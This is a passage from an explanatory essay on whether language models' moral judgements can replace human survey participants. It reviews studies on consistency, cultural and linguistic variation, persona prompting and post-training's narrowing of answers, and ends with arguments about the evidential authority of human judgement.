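People's verdicts can change much more than this, as they did between turning a trolley onto one man and pushing a man into its path. *A moral Turing test* reports that two versions of GPT-3.5 reproduced the difference in verdicts between personal and impersonal harm. Anyone who thinks personal contact is morally irrelevant will call this a bias that people and models share, but it is a success if the aim is to predict what residents will say.

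### Whether principles and verdicts fit together

If a model's verdicts come from principles, the values it states should help to predict them. *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024), the experiment with GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 that MINT reviews, tested this with two sets of questions. The first was a standard questionnaire that asks how relevant certain considerations are to right and wrong, such as whether someone acted unfairly. The second used 68 short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as a student copying a classmate's answers in an exam. Someone who says that fairness matters greatly should strongly condemn the student.

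They measured the connection with R², the share of the variation in verdicts that the questionnaire scores account for. Earlier research on people had found values between 0.17 and 0.38, depending on the kind of wrong. GPT-4's values were all below 0.06, and Claude's highest was about 0.10. Claude's few significant links were also odd, because its score for purity, which concerns disgust and sanctity, predicted its verdicts on every kind of wrong, including unfairness.

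Nunes and colleagues describe this as hypocrisy, but their method may understate how well the models' verdicts fit their values. They treated each run of a model as a separate participant. Some people care more about loyalty than others, and that difference shows up in both their questionnaire answers and their verdicts, whereas runs of one model differ mostly by chance. If the model's values were the same in every run, there would be almost no variation for the questionnaire to predict, and R² would be low even if the verdicts fitted the values perfectly. A fairer test would compare many models, or change a model's professed values and check whether its verdicts change to match.

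The Allen Institute for AI released an earlier system, Delphi, in October 2021. Its developers trained it on 1.7 million human judgements about everyday situations, without giving it any general rules, and had it classify new situations as good, bad or discretionary. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, reasoned that if Delphi could judge new situations, it must have learned some general principles from these examples. This resembles Mikhail's argument for tacit rules in people, and Prinz's objection also applies, since Delphi might simply have compared each new situation with similar ones from its training.

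Fraser and colleagues looked for the principles behind Delphi's judgements by rewriting morality questionnaires so that Delphi could answer them. Delphi gave the most weight to personal autonomy, care and fairness, much as young, English-speaking North Americans do. Most of the people who supplied its training judgements probably came from similar groups. Delphi agreed with every statement that everyone's welfare counts equally, and with none that permitted harming someone for a greater good.

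Verdicts on individual cases would not have revealed this last result. Delphi rated running over one person to save four as better than running over four to save one. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, would agree, but so would someone who thinks both acts are wrong, because killing four people is worse than killing one. To identify a principle, researchers need cases on which the rival principles disagree.

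The questionnaires also exposed problems with language. In part of one questionnaire, Delphi agreed with every original statement and rejected almost every direct negation, so the researchers had to use milder wordings to tell its values apart. It almost always agreed with statements like "Sometimes I am proud of my country", apparently because anything that is always true is also sometimes true. People would usually take the sentence to mean "sometimes but not always". A principle that researchers infer from such answers may partly reflect how the system handles a word. Delphi is several generations old, and its trouble with "sometimes" is weak evidence about current models, but it is still difficult to separate values from wording.

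### A more optimistic reading

Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that recent research has understated how well models reason about morality. They re-examine MoReBench, a benchmark by Chiu and colleagues in which professional philosophers wrote 10 to 30 criteria for a good analysis of each dilemma. An automated judge checks whether a model's answer meets each criterion. Even strong models had met only about 60% to 75% of the criteria.

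Zhu and Lazar point out that the philosophers listed everything a good answer might mention, whereas the models wrote an answer. A good essay may leave out some considerations, including ones its writer knows about. So Zhu and Lazar asked the models to list criteria too. On 100 dilemmas, Gemini 2.5 Pro's lists captured 84% of the content of the philosophers' lists, GPT-5.4's captured 88% and Claude Opus 4.6's captured 89%. The models' essays on the same dilemmas scored between 68% and 72%.

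More than twice as many points also appeared only in the models' lists as appeared only in the philosophers' lists. Many of the models' additional points concerned practical wisdom, such as separating facts from assumptions or suggesting steps to take. Zhu and Lazar accept that some people would not count these as moral considerations.

They also blame the benchmark's wording. Its instructions required each criterion to be general enough for most good answers to meet, but 44% were too specific. After GPT-5.4 rewrote these and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, the average score of 13 models rose from 71% to 89%.

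This is good evidence that models know which considerations bear on a dilemma, but weaker evidence that they weigh them well. Language models did much of the matching, rewriting and scoring, and a looser criterion is easier for anyone to meet. Small models also did surprisingly well. Lists from Llama 3.2 3B, for example, captured 81% of the philosophers' content. The task may mainly reward knowing common moral considerations, which any model could learn from its training text.

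A model can produce the relevant moral considerations and still give unstable verdicts. Llama 3.1 8B captured 86% of the philosophers' content, while its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, gave consistent answers to barely 1% of Oh and Demberg's dilemmas. These are different models, so the comparison is only suggestive. A model asked about the ventilator might correctly mention prognosis, remaining years of life, fairness between generations and the case for a lottery, then choose a different patient when someone changed the labels.

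Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional details shifted models' judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. They accept that a model may list criteria well and still be influenced by such details. Their results therefore count against the claim that models are ignorant of moral considerations, but do little to weaken the evidence that models' verdicts are unstable.

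### Errors of performance or of competence

When English speakers reject the sentence about the rat, the cat and the dog, linguists attribute this to limited memory rather than a missing grammatical rule. A defender of models could likewise argue that a model has learned sound moral principles, but that labels, punctuation and odd wording interfere with how it applies them.

As a control, Oh and Demberg gave the models cases with an obvious answer, in which the car could either kill pedestrians or swerve and spare everyone. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 99% of the time with numbered cases and 94% with lettered ones. Oh and Demberg concluded that the model understood the task and that it failed on real dilemmas because it couldn't represent or combine values.

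That conclusion does not quite follow, because a small preference for a label could decide a close case even if it had little effect on a clear one. The model may have had no principle for the dilemmas, or it may have had one that left the options nearly balanced.

Researchers can begin to separate these possibilities by balancing the irrelevant features. Suppose a model chooses the younger patient 90% of the time when she appears first and 30% of the time when she appears second. The model has a strong position bias, which *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* defines as a preference for an option based on its order. Averaging the two figures gives 60%, a much weaker preference for youth than the 90% that a survey would have reported if it always listed her first.

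The 60% might reflect a principle, but the average alone cannot show this. The preference should also change in an orderly way with relevant features. For example, it might shrink as the gap between the patients' ages narrows from 45 years to one, and reverse when the younger patient's prognosis becomes poor enough. The same pattern should predict the model's verdicts on cases that researchers did not use to find it. After Oh and Demberg balanced their dilemmas, some of the larger models kept a few preferences, and Llama 3.1 most reliably preferred saving more lives and saving people over pets. The evidence for an underlying competence is therefore stronger for those two preferences than for the age preference.

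Evidence about what causes the errors would also help. Oh and Demberg cite earlier research that found that the order of options affects models' answers to ordinary multiple-choice questions. This supports the performance explanation for order effects, because their cause seems unrelated to morality.

The mistakes Schröder and colleagues found are harder to excuse. GPT-4o-mini's ten ratings of shaving the elder averaged -3.82, with a standard deviation of only 0.17, so asking more often would not have corrected the answer. Perhaps the model read "shave" as a typo for "shame", although the instructions had warned that surprising words were not errors. Researchers could check by asking it to describe what happened to the elder before it rates the act. If it then gave a milder rating, misreading would be a plausible explanation. If it described an ordinary shave and still condemned it, its moral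 judgement would more likely be at fault.

People's performance errors often shrink when they have more time to think. Sauter and Schirmer found only marginal differences when they let models reason before answering, so haste does not seem to explain the context effects. They also compared the numbers that Llama 3.1 8B computes internally for a plain dilemma with those for its emotional version, and averaged the differences over many dilemmas. Adding a multiple of this average while the model processed a new case made it more sensitive to emotion, and subtracting a multiple made it less sensitive. They did the same for relationships and for benefits.

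With this method, a developer can adjust the sensitivity but cannot identify the undistorted setting. Linguists have reasons to prefer the judgements of a rested, attentive speaker, and they can explain how tiredness affects her. Nobody has a comparable account of a model's normal conditions. Without one, no result would count against the model, because a defender could attribute unwelcome verdicts to performance and welcome ones to competence.

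A model could pass all these tests and still follow a principle that the residents reject. For example, it might give the ventilator to the younger patient whenever the age gap exceeds ten years, regardless of labels and wording, when most residents would prefer to draw lots.

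## Culture, disagreement and the spread of human answers

A model that favours the younger patient where most residents would draw lots has learned something different from what the residents learned. People and models both learn moral dispositions (tendencies to approve of some acts and condemn others) from earlier people, but they learn them in different ways. This difference helps to explain why a model's answers often vary less than a population's.

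### Upbringing and training

On Prinz's account, a child learns moral rules by being corrected and by copying her parents' emotions. Most of the people who correct her belong to one community, or to a few if her family has moved. She also lives with the results of what she does. If she cheats at games, other children stop playing with her.

A base model learns by predicting text from many communities. Some writers defend prioritising young people for scarce medical treatment and others call it unjust, and the model gets better at predicting both. Developers then post-train the model on ratings or written principles that they have chosen.

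The comparison holds up to a point, because the child and the model both start from other people's judgements and neither simply stores them. *One Model, Many Morals* traced more than 26,000 model responses to training text and found a word-for-word overlap of only about 3%, although this does not rule out paraphrase. Post-training also resembles correcting a child, since it makes approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely.

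The comparison fails because a model is corrected by different people and faces different consequences for its mistakes. A model that recommends a cruel policy loses no friends and does not face the patient's family. The people who rate its answers were not chosen to represent the city, so its values may end up closer to some residents' than to others'. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models to rate 116 short descriptions of wrongdoing and compared the ratings with those of a representative American sample. On average, the models condemned cruelty and unfairness more severely than people did, and disloyalty and disobedience less severely, a pattern that psychologists associate with American liberals. Among most companies' models, the more capable ones differed more from the public. Kirgis calls the results preliminary and could not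 tell whether they came from the training text or from post-training.

The most important difference for a survey is that 1,000 residents each had a separate upbringing, while 1,000 answers from one model all come from a single course of training. The residents disagree partly because they had different parents, religions, jobs and illnesses. A base model could in principle make up for this, since it learned from millions of writers and might reproduce their disagreements in its probabilities. But people who write about ventilators are not a representative sample of the city, and post-training then changes the probabilities.

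### Measuring the match between two spreads

Suppose 55% of residents think it is permissible to give the last ventilator to the younger patient, 45% think it is not, and the model answers "permissible" every time. The model matches the majority but gets the other 45% of answers wrong. Its answers would also be the same if residents had split 95 to 5, so the hospitals could not tell the two cases apart, although a board facing the 55 to 45 split has much more reason to set up an appeals process and explain itself in public.

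Distributional agreement is a match between the whole spread of model answers and the whole spread of human answers, and not only between their averages. One measure of how far two spreads are from matching is the total variation distance:

D = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

where P(y) is the proportion of people who give answer y, Q(y) is the proportion of model runs that give it, and the sum covers all the possible answers. In this case, D is half of |0.55 − 1| + |0.45 − 0|, which is 0.45. A distance of 0 means that the proportions are identical, and 1 means that people and the model never give the same answer. D is also the smallest share of the model's answers that someone would have to change to reproduce the residents' proportions.

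The measure does not account for how close different answers are to each other. If everyone rates a rule at 50 out of 100, a model that always answers 49 scores as badly as one that always answers 0. For ratings, a better measure is how far the model's answers would have to move to match the human ones, which Liu and Reiter used for judgements of grammar.

A low distance on one question also proves little. A weighted coin that comes up heads 55% of the time would have a distance close to 0 on the ventilator question. Researchers therefore need many questions on which people divide in different proportions, to see whether the spread of the model's answers changes with the spread of theirs.

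### Dilemmas that divide people

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) assembled such a set, the Moral Dilemma Dataset, from a Reddit forum where people describe something they have done, such as refusing to pay for a brother's graduate school, and ask others whether they were in the wrong. The dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgements, about 32 per dilemma. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each post in neutral language so that models would be less likely to recognise it or automatically side with the narrator.

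Ten models judged each dilemma as many times as people had. With only two possible answers, the total variation distance between a model's answers and people's is the difference in how often each found the behaviour acceptable. This distance averaged 0.25 for the best models (GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini) and 0.28 for Claude models. Pooling answers from all the models reduced it to 0.22.

The averages hide how much the models' accuracy depended on human agreement. When at least 90% of people agreed, the models came close to the human proportions. On the most divided dilemmas, the distance rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.3 for the pool, and even the best models often gave the same answer almost every time. Flipping a fair coin would have matched people better on these dilemmas, because they split between 50–50 and 60–40, so the coin would be off by at most 0.1, plus a few percentage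 points of random variation.

The models' reasons were also less varied. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that people and models mentioned into 60 types. Nine of the ten most common types were the same for both, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The people in this comparison are English-speaking Reddit users who chose to comment, so the values a city's residents mention might be more or less varied than theirs.

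The problem was more extreme in earlier models. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) ran 14 psychology studies on text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3.5 that Dillion and colleagues also tested, about 1,000 times each. In six of the studies, the model gave the same answer to a central question in at least 99% of runs. Park and colleagues called this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered matters of opinion as though they had a single right answer.

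One of the six studies used the trolley cases of Frank, who pushes a man off a footbridge, and Denise, who diverts the trolley. The model judged Frank's act impermissible in every run and Denise's permissible in 36% of runs. Among Hauser's respondents, 11% had approved of Frank's act and 89% of Denise's. The model's answers were therefore much further from people's on Denise, where they varied between runs (a distance of 0.53), than on Frank, where they were unanimous (0.11).

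Some of the unanimity reflected extreme position bias rather than opinion. When Park and colleagues asked about political orientation, 99.6% of the runs returned "strongly conservative". When they reversed the order of the options, 99.3% returned "strongly liberal". Both answers were the last option on the list.

### How post-training narrows the range

A common kind of post-training gives each possible answer a score, called a reward, and adjusts the model to earn more reward without moving too far from the base model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the mathematics. If this training works perfectly, the new probability of an answer y is

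P_new(y) = P_base(y) × e^(β × r(y)) / Z

where r(y) is the reward for the answer, β says how hard the training pushes, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A slight majority among raters can lead a model to give the same answer almost every time. Suppose a base model answers "permissible" 55% of the time, and raters slightly prefer that answer, so its reward is 0.1 higher. If β is 10, the odds of "permissible" grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), and the trained model gives that answer 77% of the time. If β is 50, the odds grow by a factor of about 148, and the model gives that answer more than 99% of the time.

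Comparisons of real models give similar results. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) put 200 factual questions to the base and post-trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, ten times each, and grouped similar answers. With the base model, all ten answers fell into one group for 1% of the questions, compared with 28.5% for the post-trained model. This may be an improvement on factual questions, but *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that base models predict human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The differences were small on average but grew from one generation of Qwen models to the next.

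Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, found that post-training had a similar drawback in models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They gave the models examples from a person's answers, or from some other varied source, and had them predict the next one. Post-training significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and improved it in seven. It usually didn't lower scores on tests of general ability, and sometimes raised them.

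They also propose a remedy called Spectrum Tuning. The researchers compiled more than 90 tasks, most with answers that naturally vary, set some aside for testing, and continued training a base model on the rest. Each training example describes a task and then lists many answers in random order, such as one person's replies to a series of survey questions. The model has to assign a probability to each answer before seeing it. For the first answer, it has only the description to go on, so it does best by matching its probabilities to the proportions of the real answers. If the answers all come from one person, it then does best by shifting towards that person's views as it sees more of their answers.

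One test used answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, which the researchers had kept out of training. They reported a loss, which is higher when a model gave less probability to the person's actual answer. The table converts this loss back into a typical probability (the geometric mean).

| Model family | Base | Post-trained | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
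| Gemma 3 12B | 22% | 2% | 26% |
| Qwen3 14B | 18% | 1% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 17% | 24% |

The models differed far less in how often their first choice was right, which ranged from 39% to 44%. The post-trained Gemma and Qwen models guessed people's answers about as well as the others, but when their first choice was wrong, they had given almost no probability to the answer the person gave. A researcher who checked only the first choices would have missed this.

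Sorensen and colleagues report that their method also brings the distribution of models' answers closer to that of people's answers on datasets not used in training. But the method learns these distributions from human answers, so someone still has to collect those answers.

Preserving variety in a model's answers does not seem to improve its moral reasoning. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026) found that training methods that preserve a range of answers did not score significantly better on moral reasoning benchmarks than methods that only maximise reward. Those benchmarks score individual answers, though. Even if a model gave an excellent answer about ventilators every time, the hospitals would still not know how many residents disagree with it.

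### Languages and the people who speak them

Human moral codes vary between cultures, and models give different answers in different languages. It doesn't follow that a model questioned in Hindi answers as Hindi speakers would.

*One Model, Many Morals* tested this with UniMoral, a set of dilemmas that native speakers of six languages had judged in their own language. It compared the verdicts of 13 open models with the majority verdict of each language's speakers, using F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. The models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The models' verdicts therefore changed with the language, but often away from its speakers' verdicts. Since the target was the majority verdict, even a perfect score would not show that a model had captured disagreement among speakers.

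The models' explanations varied less than their verdicts. In explanations from Qwen3.5 27B, the model with the best scores, reasoning about consequences was the most common kind in every language except Hindi, where appeals to duty were most common.

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, covered many more countries. They asked GPT-4o-mini 13 questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, such as whether cheating on taxes or having an abortion can be justified, in the languages used in the surveys. The model's answers varied by language but matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. The answers also differed less between Western and non-Western countries than the survey responses did.

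In nearly every language, the model condemned tax cheating, bribery and fare dodging more severely than the public did. But it was generally more permissive of political violence than the public was. People in most countries reject political violence, while the model's answers varied more from country to country.

A model's answers in a language can differ from those of the language's speakers for several reasons. People who share a language may hold different views in different countries, but Vicario and colleagues had to assign the same Spanish answers to Argentina, Chile and Mexico. The text available in a language may also come from translators, journalists and other people whose views are unusual among its speakers. A model may make more mistakes in languages it understands less well. Finally, post-training that rewards the same answers in every language can override what a model has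 learned from the text in each one.

In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) looked for one cause of the differences. People who live with corrupt officials may come to see a small bribe as a reasonable way to get a permit. If their writing reflects this attitude, a model might learn it along with their language. Powdthavee had six models rate the acceptability of such acts in nine languages, from Danish, spoken in a country with very little corruption, to Bengali.

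A first study, with 48,128 ratings, found no support for the idea. Powdthavee suspected that explicit mentions of bribery or corruption had triggered a uniform response learned in post-training, so a second study added versions that did not name the failing institutions. The main planned comparison, between these versions and the explicit ones, was again not statistically significant. A secondary comparison showed that ratings varied more between languages for the versions without named institutions than for ordinary personal dilemmas.

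Powdthavee also tested whether ratings differed more between languages whose countries had more different institutions. The correlation was only 0.16 across all nine languages, which could easily be chance. It rose to 0.52 without Chinese, but he decided to exclude Chinese after seeing the results, and he describes the finding as a hypothesis for future work. The study compared the models with indices of corruption, the rule of law and press freedom, not with anyone's moral judgements, so even a strong correlation would not have shown that the models answer as Danish or Bengali speakers do.

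### Answering as someone else

If a model's ordinary answers are too uniform, researchers can try persona prompting, in which they tell the model to answer as a given kind of person and vary the description between runs. The hospitals could write 1,000 descriptions that match the city's census.

Assigning a model an age, sex and similar traits recovers little of the variation in human answers that models miss. Park and colleagues repeated the footbridge case with random combinations of race, age, religion and education, and Frank's act was still judged impermissible in all 982 runs. Russo and colleagues tried personas that matched the ages and genders of the Reddit commenters, but the average distance from human judgements was about 0.28, no better than GPT-4o-mini without personas. Powdthavee cites a study by Haslett and colleagues in which models answering in Mandarin gave responses closer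 to Western values than to Chinese ones, and a Chinese persona reduced this only marginally.

Personas can also replace uniform answers with stereotyped ones. Suppose half the city's adults are under 50, and 70% of them approve of giving priority to the younger patient, compared with 40% of those aged 50 and over. A model has learned that younger people favour the rule and older people oppose it, so it gives each persona the typical answer for its age.

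| | Residents who approve | Model answers that approve | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 70% | 100% | 0.30 |
| 50 and over | 40% | 0% | 0.40 |
| Whole city | 55% | 50% | 0.05 |

The model's answers closely match those of the city as a whole, but they turn a moderate difference between age groups into a complete one, leaving out every older person who approves and every younger person who objects. The hospitals would prepare for a conflict between generations that does not exist. They would need to compare the model's answers with real people's answers within each age group to catch this error.

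Stereotyping is most likely when the training text closely associates a label with a view, and when outsiders wrote most of the text about a group. Powdthavee describes earlier research in which models overestimated the moral concern of Western populations and underestimated that of others. Giving a model a persona may also capture something different from having it answer in the group's own language. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared the two approaches on 600 requests for advice about personal relationships, across 12 languages, and found that they produced different styles of advice. The study examined style, not moral verdicts, but the results should have been similar if both approaches revealed how a community gives advice.

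Demographic labels are also a weak guide to people's values. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, grouped people by the values their past judgements implied. These groups predicted individual judgements far better than demographic groups of the same size. A model would probably predict a resident's judgements better if it knew she thinks everyone deserves a full life than if it knew she is 70.

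Personas that describe values have done better in tests on moral dilemmas. Russo and colleagues counted how often people appealed to each of the 60 values when discussing a given topic, such as family or work. Before each run, they drew a few values at random, weighted by those counts, and told the model to judge the dilemma with those values in mind. The average distance between the model's judgements and people's fell from 0.22 to 0.08.

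The reported drop in distance on the most divided dilemmas, from 0.31 to 0.05, looks too good. With about 32 answers to each dilemma, even a model that predicted the true proportion exactly would typically miss by about 0.07 by chance. The values also came from comments on the same set of dilemmas. In a more trustworthy test on 300 new dilemmas, the distance fell from 0.24 to 0.11. That is still a large improvement, and the model was not given people's judgements of any particular case.

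A well-described persona will still fail if the model can no longer represent the persona's view. Dierking and colleagues trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side of a disagreement about values, for example towards personal choice and away from loyalty to the group. At first, the models could answer from either side when told to. As training went on, they increasingly gave the favoured answer whichever side the researchers requested, even on topics the training had not covered.

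Dierking and colleagues tested whether the models could recognise the requested view even when they did not express it, by asking which of two answers expressed a given view. In most of the failed cases, the models could not identify the correct answer. Further training on these recognition questions alone restored much of the lost ability. Commercial models may have lost less, because companies combine many aims in training, while the experiment's training was deliberately one-sided. Before relying on personas, the hospitals could run the same check by asking the model which of two answers a supporter of the lottery would give.

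## Whether a model's judgement carries the authority of a person's

Suppose developers closed every gap researchers have found, so that a model's answers matched the residents' in average, spread and the reasons behind them. The hospitals would then have an accurate forecast of a survey, but none of the answers would have come from a resident. Whether this matters depends on why a person's judgement carries weight as evidence.

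### The argument from expression

The central argument against replacing people has four steps:

1. Value elicitation seeks to find out what certain people value.
2. A judgement is direct evidence of what those people value only if it expresses the values of at least one of them.
3. A language model's output does not express the values of any of them.
4. A language model's output is therefore at best indirect evidence of what those people value.

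A judgement expresses a person's values if she makes it and those values help to cause it. For example, a resident expresses her values if she objects to giving the young priority because she thinks every life counts equally, but not if she ticks "acceptable" only because she is impatient to finish the survey.

The first premise fits the hospitals' survey, which is about the people of one city, but not every project that collects moral judgements. If a board wanted to know which rule is right, regardless of what the residents thought, it could consult wise people anywhere, and the argument would not apply.

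People often learn about one person's values from another person's judgement, so the second premise might seem too strict. When a patient is unconscious, for example, doctors may ask his wife what he would have wanted. Her answer can be excellent evidence, but only because she knows him well. The doctors would give it little weight if they learned the couple had not spoken for ten years. Evidence is indirect when its value depends on a link between the source and the person whose values are in question.

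People can dispute the third premise in two ways. One is to say that models have values of their own. Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, doubt that the models of the time did. They call a system weakly aligned if it gives acceptable answers without understanding the values at stake. It could protect privacy, for instance, by following a list of data it must not disclose. Strong alignment would require it to understand what human values are, reason about people's intentions and represent the effects of actions.

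In tests in 2023 and 2024, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all did well on questions that mentioned dignity, such as whether a policeman violated an Indian man's dignity by ordering him off a pavement in South Africa. In four other scenarios, a value was at stake but the question did not point to it. The systems' twelve answers included one clear success and two mixed results. Those systems are long out of date, and current ones may do much better.

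The third premise would hold even if models had sincere values. Such a model would express its own values, just as a resident of another city would express hers. The argument requires only that the model is not one of the people the hospitals are asking about.

The other way to dispute the premise is to say that a model expresses the residents' values at second hand. Dillion and colleagues suggested that models trained on human writing "indirectly capture millions of human minds". Perhaps a model's answer expresses the values of the people who wrote its training text, just as a letter still expresses its writer's values when someone else reads it aloud. But the letter's writer meant what they wrote, whereas a model's answer draws on a great many writers, and usually none of them has considered the question or would endorse the answer.

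A digital twin is a model set up to imitate one person. *AI Surrogacy in Psychological Research*, by D'Alessandro and Thompson, describes a 2024 experiment in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues built digital twins by giving GPT-4o transcripts of long interviews with individual people. The twins reproduced people's answers to a general social survey 85% as well as the people themselves did when they reproduced their own earlier answers. The figure was 80% for personality tests and 66% for economic games.

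Suppose a resident's twin approves of the ventilator rule, but she then says she does not. Unless she has misread the question, the hospitals should record her answer and treat the twin's as an error. Her authority resembles speaker authority, the special weight of speakers' judgements about their own language. If most residents reject a rule after considering it, the city does not accept the rule, even if a model predicted otherwise.

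The argument from expression therefore seems sound for projects about particular people. But indirect evidence can be strong. A wife of forty years may describe her husband's wishes better than he would in a hurried questionnaire. The argument shows that the hospitals need some reason to trust a model as a guide to the residents, but it doesn't rule out their having one.

### A corpus that answers questions

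The strongest reply to the argument compares a model to a dictionary or a corpus (a large collection of recorded language). A learner can use a dictionary to find out what English speakers mean by a word, even though the dictionary is not an English speaker. Similarly, a model trained on human writing might be good evidence of what people think is right without making any moral judgements itself.

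Even some of the sharpest critics accept part of this. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) examined Delphi, a system trained on people's judgements of everyday situations. They say that if such a model fits its data and handles new cases well, its spread of verdicts should resemble a poll of the people who supplied the data. They deny that it could do more than mimic those people, but mimicking the right people would be enough for the hospitals.

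Readers can trust a dictionary because its compilers know whose usage they have recorded. The sources of Delphi's judgements are partly known. Talat and colleagues traced its training data to five earlier datasets, all of which relied at least partly on Reddit. The labellers for whom information was available were overwhelmingly white and based in the United States. Because outsiders could find this out, Fraser and colleagues could connect Delphi's apparent principles with the groups behind its training, and a hospital in Osaka would know not to rely on the model. D'Alessandro and Thompson point out that researchers often do not know what data the developers of commercial models used.

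The compilers also need to know what kind of judgement they have recorded. Delphi's answer about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", which is more health advice than a moral verdict. Its advice against drinking coffee "if you're Mormon" reflects a religious rule. A model that mixes such judgements might label giving a ventilator to a frail patient "bad" because the treatment would probably fail, although the hospitals had asked whether it would be unfair.

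A record also goes out of date. *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* (Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2023) describes a model as a snapshot of average moral opinion over some past period. It cites the change in American attitudes towards LGBT issues in the 2000s as an example of how quickly opinion can move. Similarly, a model trained on text from before a pandemic would mostly reflect what people thought about ventilators when hardly anyone had been refused one.

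Finally, someone has to check the model against people. Bayes' theorem shows why. Let A mean that most residents approve of a rule, and let M mean that the model calls it permissible. Then

P(A | M) / P(not A | M) = [P(M | A) / P(M | not A)] × [P(A) / P(not A)]

The last fraction is the odds of approval before anyone asks the model, and the second-to-last fraction is the strength of the model's answer as evidence. Suppose that in earlier surveys of many rules, the model answered "permissible" for 90% of the rules that residents approved and 30% of those they rejected. The strength of the evidence is then 90/30, or 3. If the hospitals had thought approval and rejection equally likely, the model's answer should raise their estimate of the probability of approval from 50% to 75%. They can learn these percentages only by asking residents about a range of rules, and the percentages help with a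 new rule only if it is similar to those.

Post-training can change these figures while the residents' views stay the same. If it led the model to call every official-sounding rule permissible, both percentages would approach 100% and the strength of the evidence would fall to 1, so the hospitals would learn nothing from the model's answer.

Companies have no reason to make a model's judgements match an average person's. As D'Alessandro and Thompson observe, an average person would not make an ideal chatbot, so developers train models to be more helpful than people and to avoid certain topics. Developers usually keep the scoring systems that guide this training secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell which of a model's judgements reflect people's and which reflect the developer's preferences.

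The hospitals could use a base model instead. D'Alessandro and Thompson object that base models tend to reproduce falsehoods and prejudices from their training text. That is a serious fault in an assistant but not always in a record of opinion, because an accurate record of a prejudiced city's opinions would include its prejudices. But the prejudices in the training text may belong to people other than the city's residents.

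D'Alessandro and Thompson also ask why researchers should not study the human text directly. A researcher who searches a corpus can often find out who wrote a sentence, when and in what context, while a model's answer rarely has such a clear origin. Unlike a corpus, a model can answer questions nobody has written about. It would be most useful for these questions, but there is no passage to check its answers against, so the comparison with a dictionary is weakest there.

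### What human participants add

Harding and colleagues wrote in reply to the 2023 review by Dillion and colleagues, which proposed using models to suggest hypotheses, try out survey questions and corroborate human data. They find these uses fairly plausible but deny that any of them replaces people. Scientists never needed participants to suggest hypotheses, and a model can corroborate human data only if someone has collected some.

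Trying out questions does involve participants, and they think models are a poor substitute for them. A pilot survey should reveal where people get confused, and models are too good at processing text to get confused in the same places. For example, a resident might overlook the words "with equal chances of survival" and choose the younger patient because she seems more likely to live. Testing the question on a model that read it perfectly would not reveal this problem.

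Harding and colleagues mainly argue that when a model judges a new case, researchers cannot tell whether people would agree without asking them. Suppose a model usually favours giving a ventilator to the younger of two patients, but chooses the older one when the younger is a champion swimmer. Residents might make the same choice because they think a swimmer could manage without the ventilator, or the model might have reacted to a detail that people would ignore.

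This is too strong as a general claim about instruments. A doctor can believe a surprising thermometer reading because thermometers have proved accurate at unusual temperatures as well as normal ones. It would be similarly reasonable to trust a model whose surprising predictions about people's verdicts had often been right. GPT-4o-mini's harsh rating of the shaved elder is one reason to doubt that current models can be trusted in this way.

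Harding and colleagues accept that a model's answer can justify a small change in belief. If GPT-4 classifies controlled forest burns as morally good, that makes it slightly more likely that some people would agree. But many sources can do the same, including a conversation with a taxi driver, and scientists would not publish the driver's opinion as experimental data.

They also consider a future model so accurate that researchers might stop recruiting people. They reply that moral views keep changing, so psychologists will always need frequent studies with human participants. This shows that some studies must keep asking people, but not that every study must. If opinion on ventilators changed slowly, the hospitals might survey residents every few years and use a well-tested model in between. But opinion might change most during a pandemic, when the hospitals would have the least time for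 a new survey.

Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest hold that research based on AI models will "never be an adequate substitute for understanding and replicating human thought", according to Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*. One fallacy listed in *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* is treating a match between models and people as an explanation of how people think. These objections apply more to psychology than to forecasting residents' verdicts.

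### Representation and opacity

Engineers can learn about a bridge by studying a scale model. Philosophers of science call this surrogative reasoning, and they disagree about what makes it legitimate. They also ask how much people need to know about a model's workings before trusting it. Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, argues that this question divides the two sides of the debate over replacing human participants with language models.

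On a naturalist view, a scale model represents a bridge because the two share relevant properties, such as their proportions. A language model would then represent human moral judgement only if something in the model resembled something in the mind. On a non-naturalist view, representation also depends on how scientists build and use a model and which conclusions they can draw from it. A language model could then represent residents for one purpose, such as ranking clear cases, but not for another.

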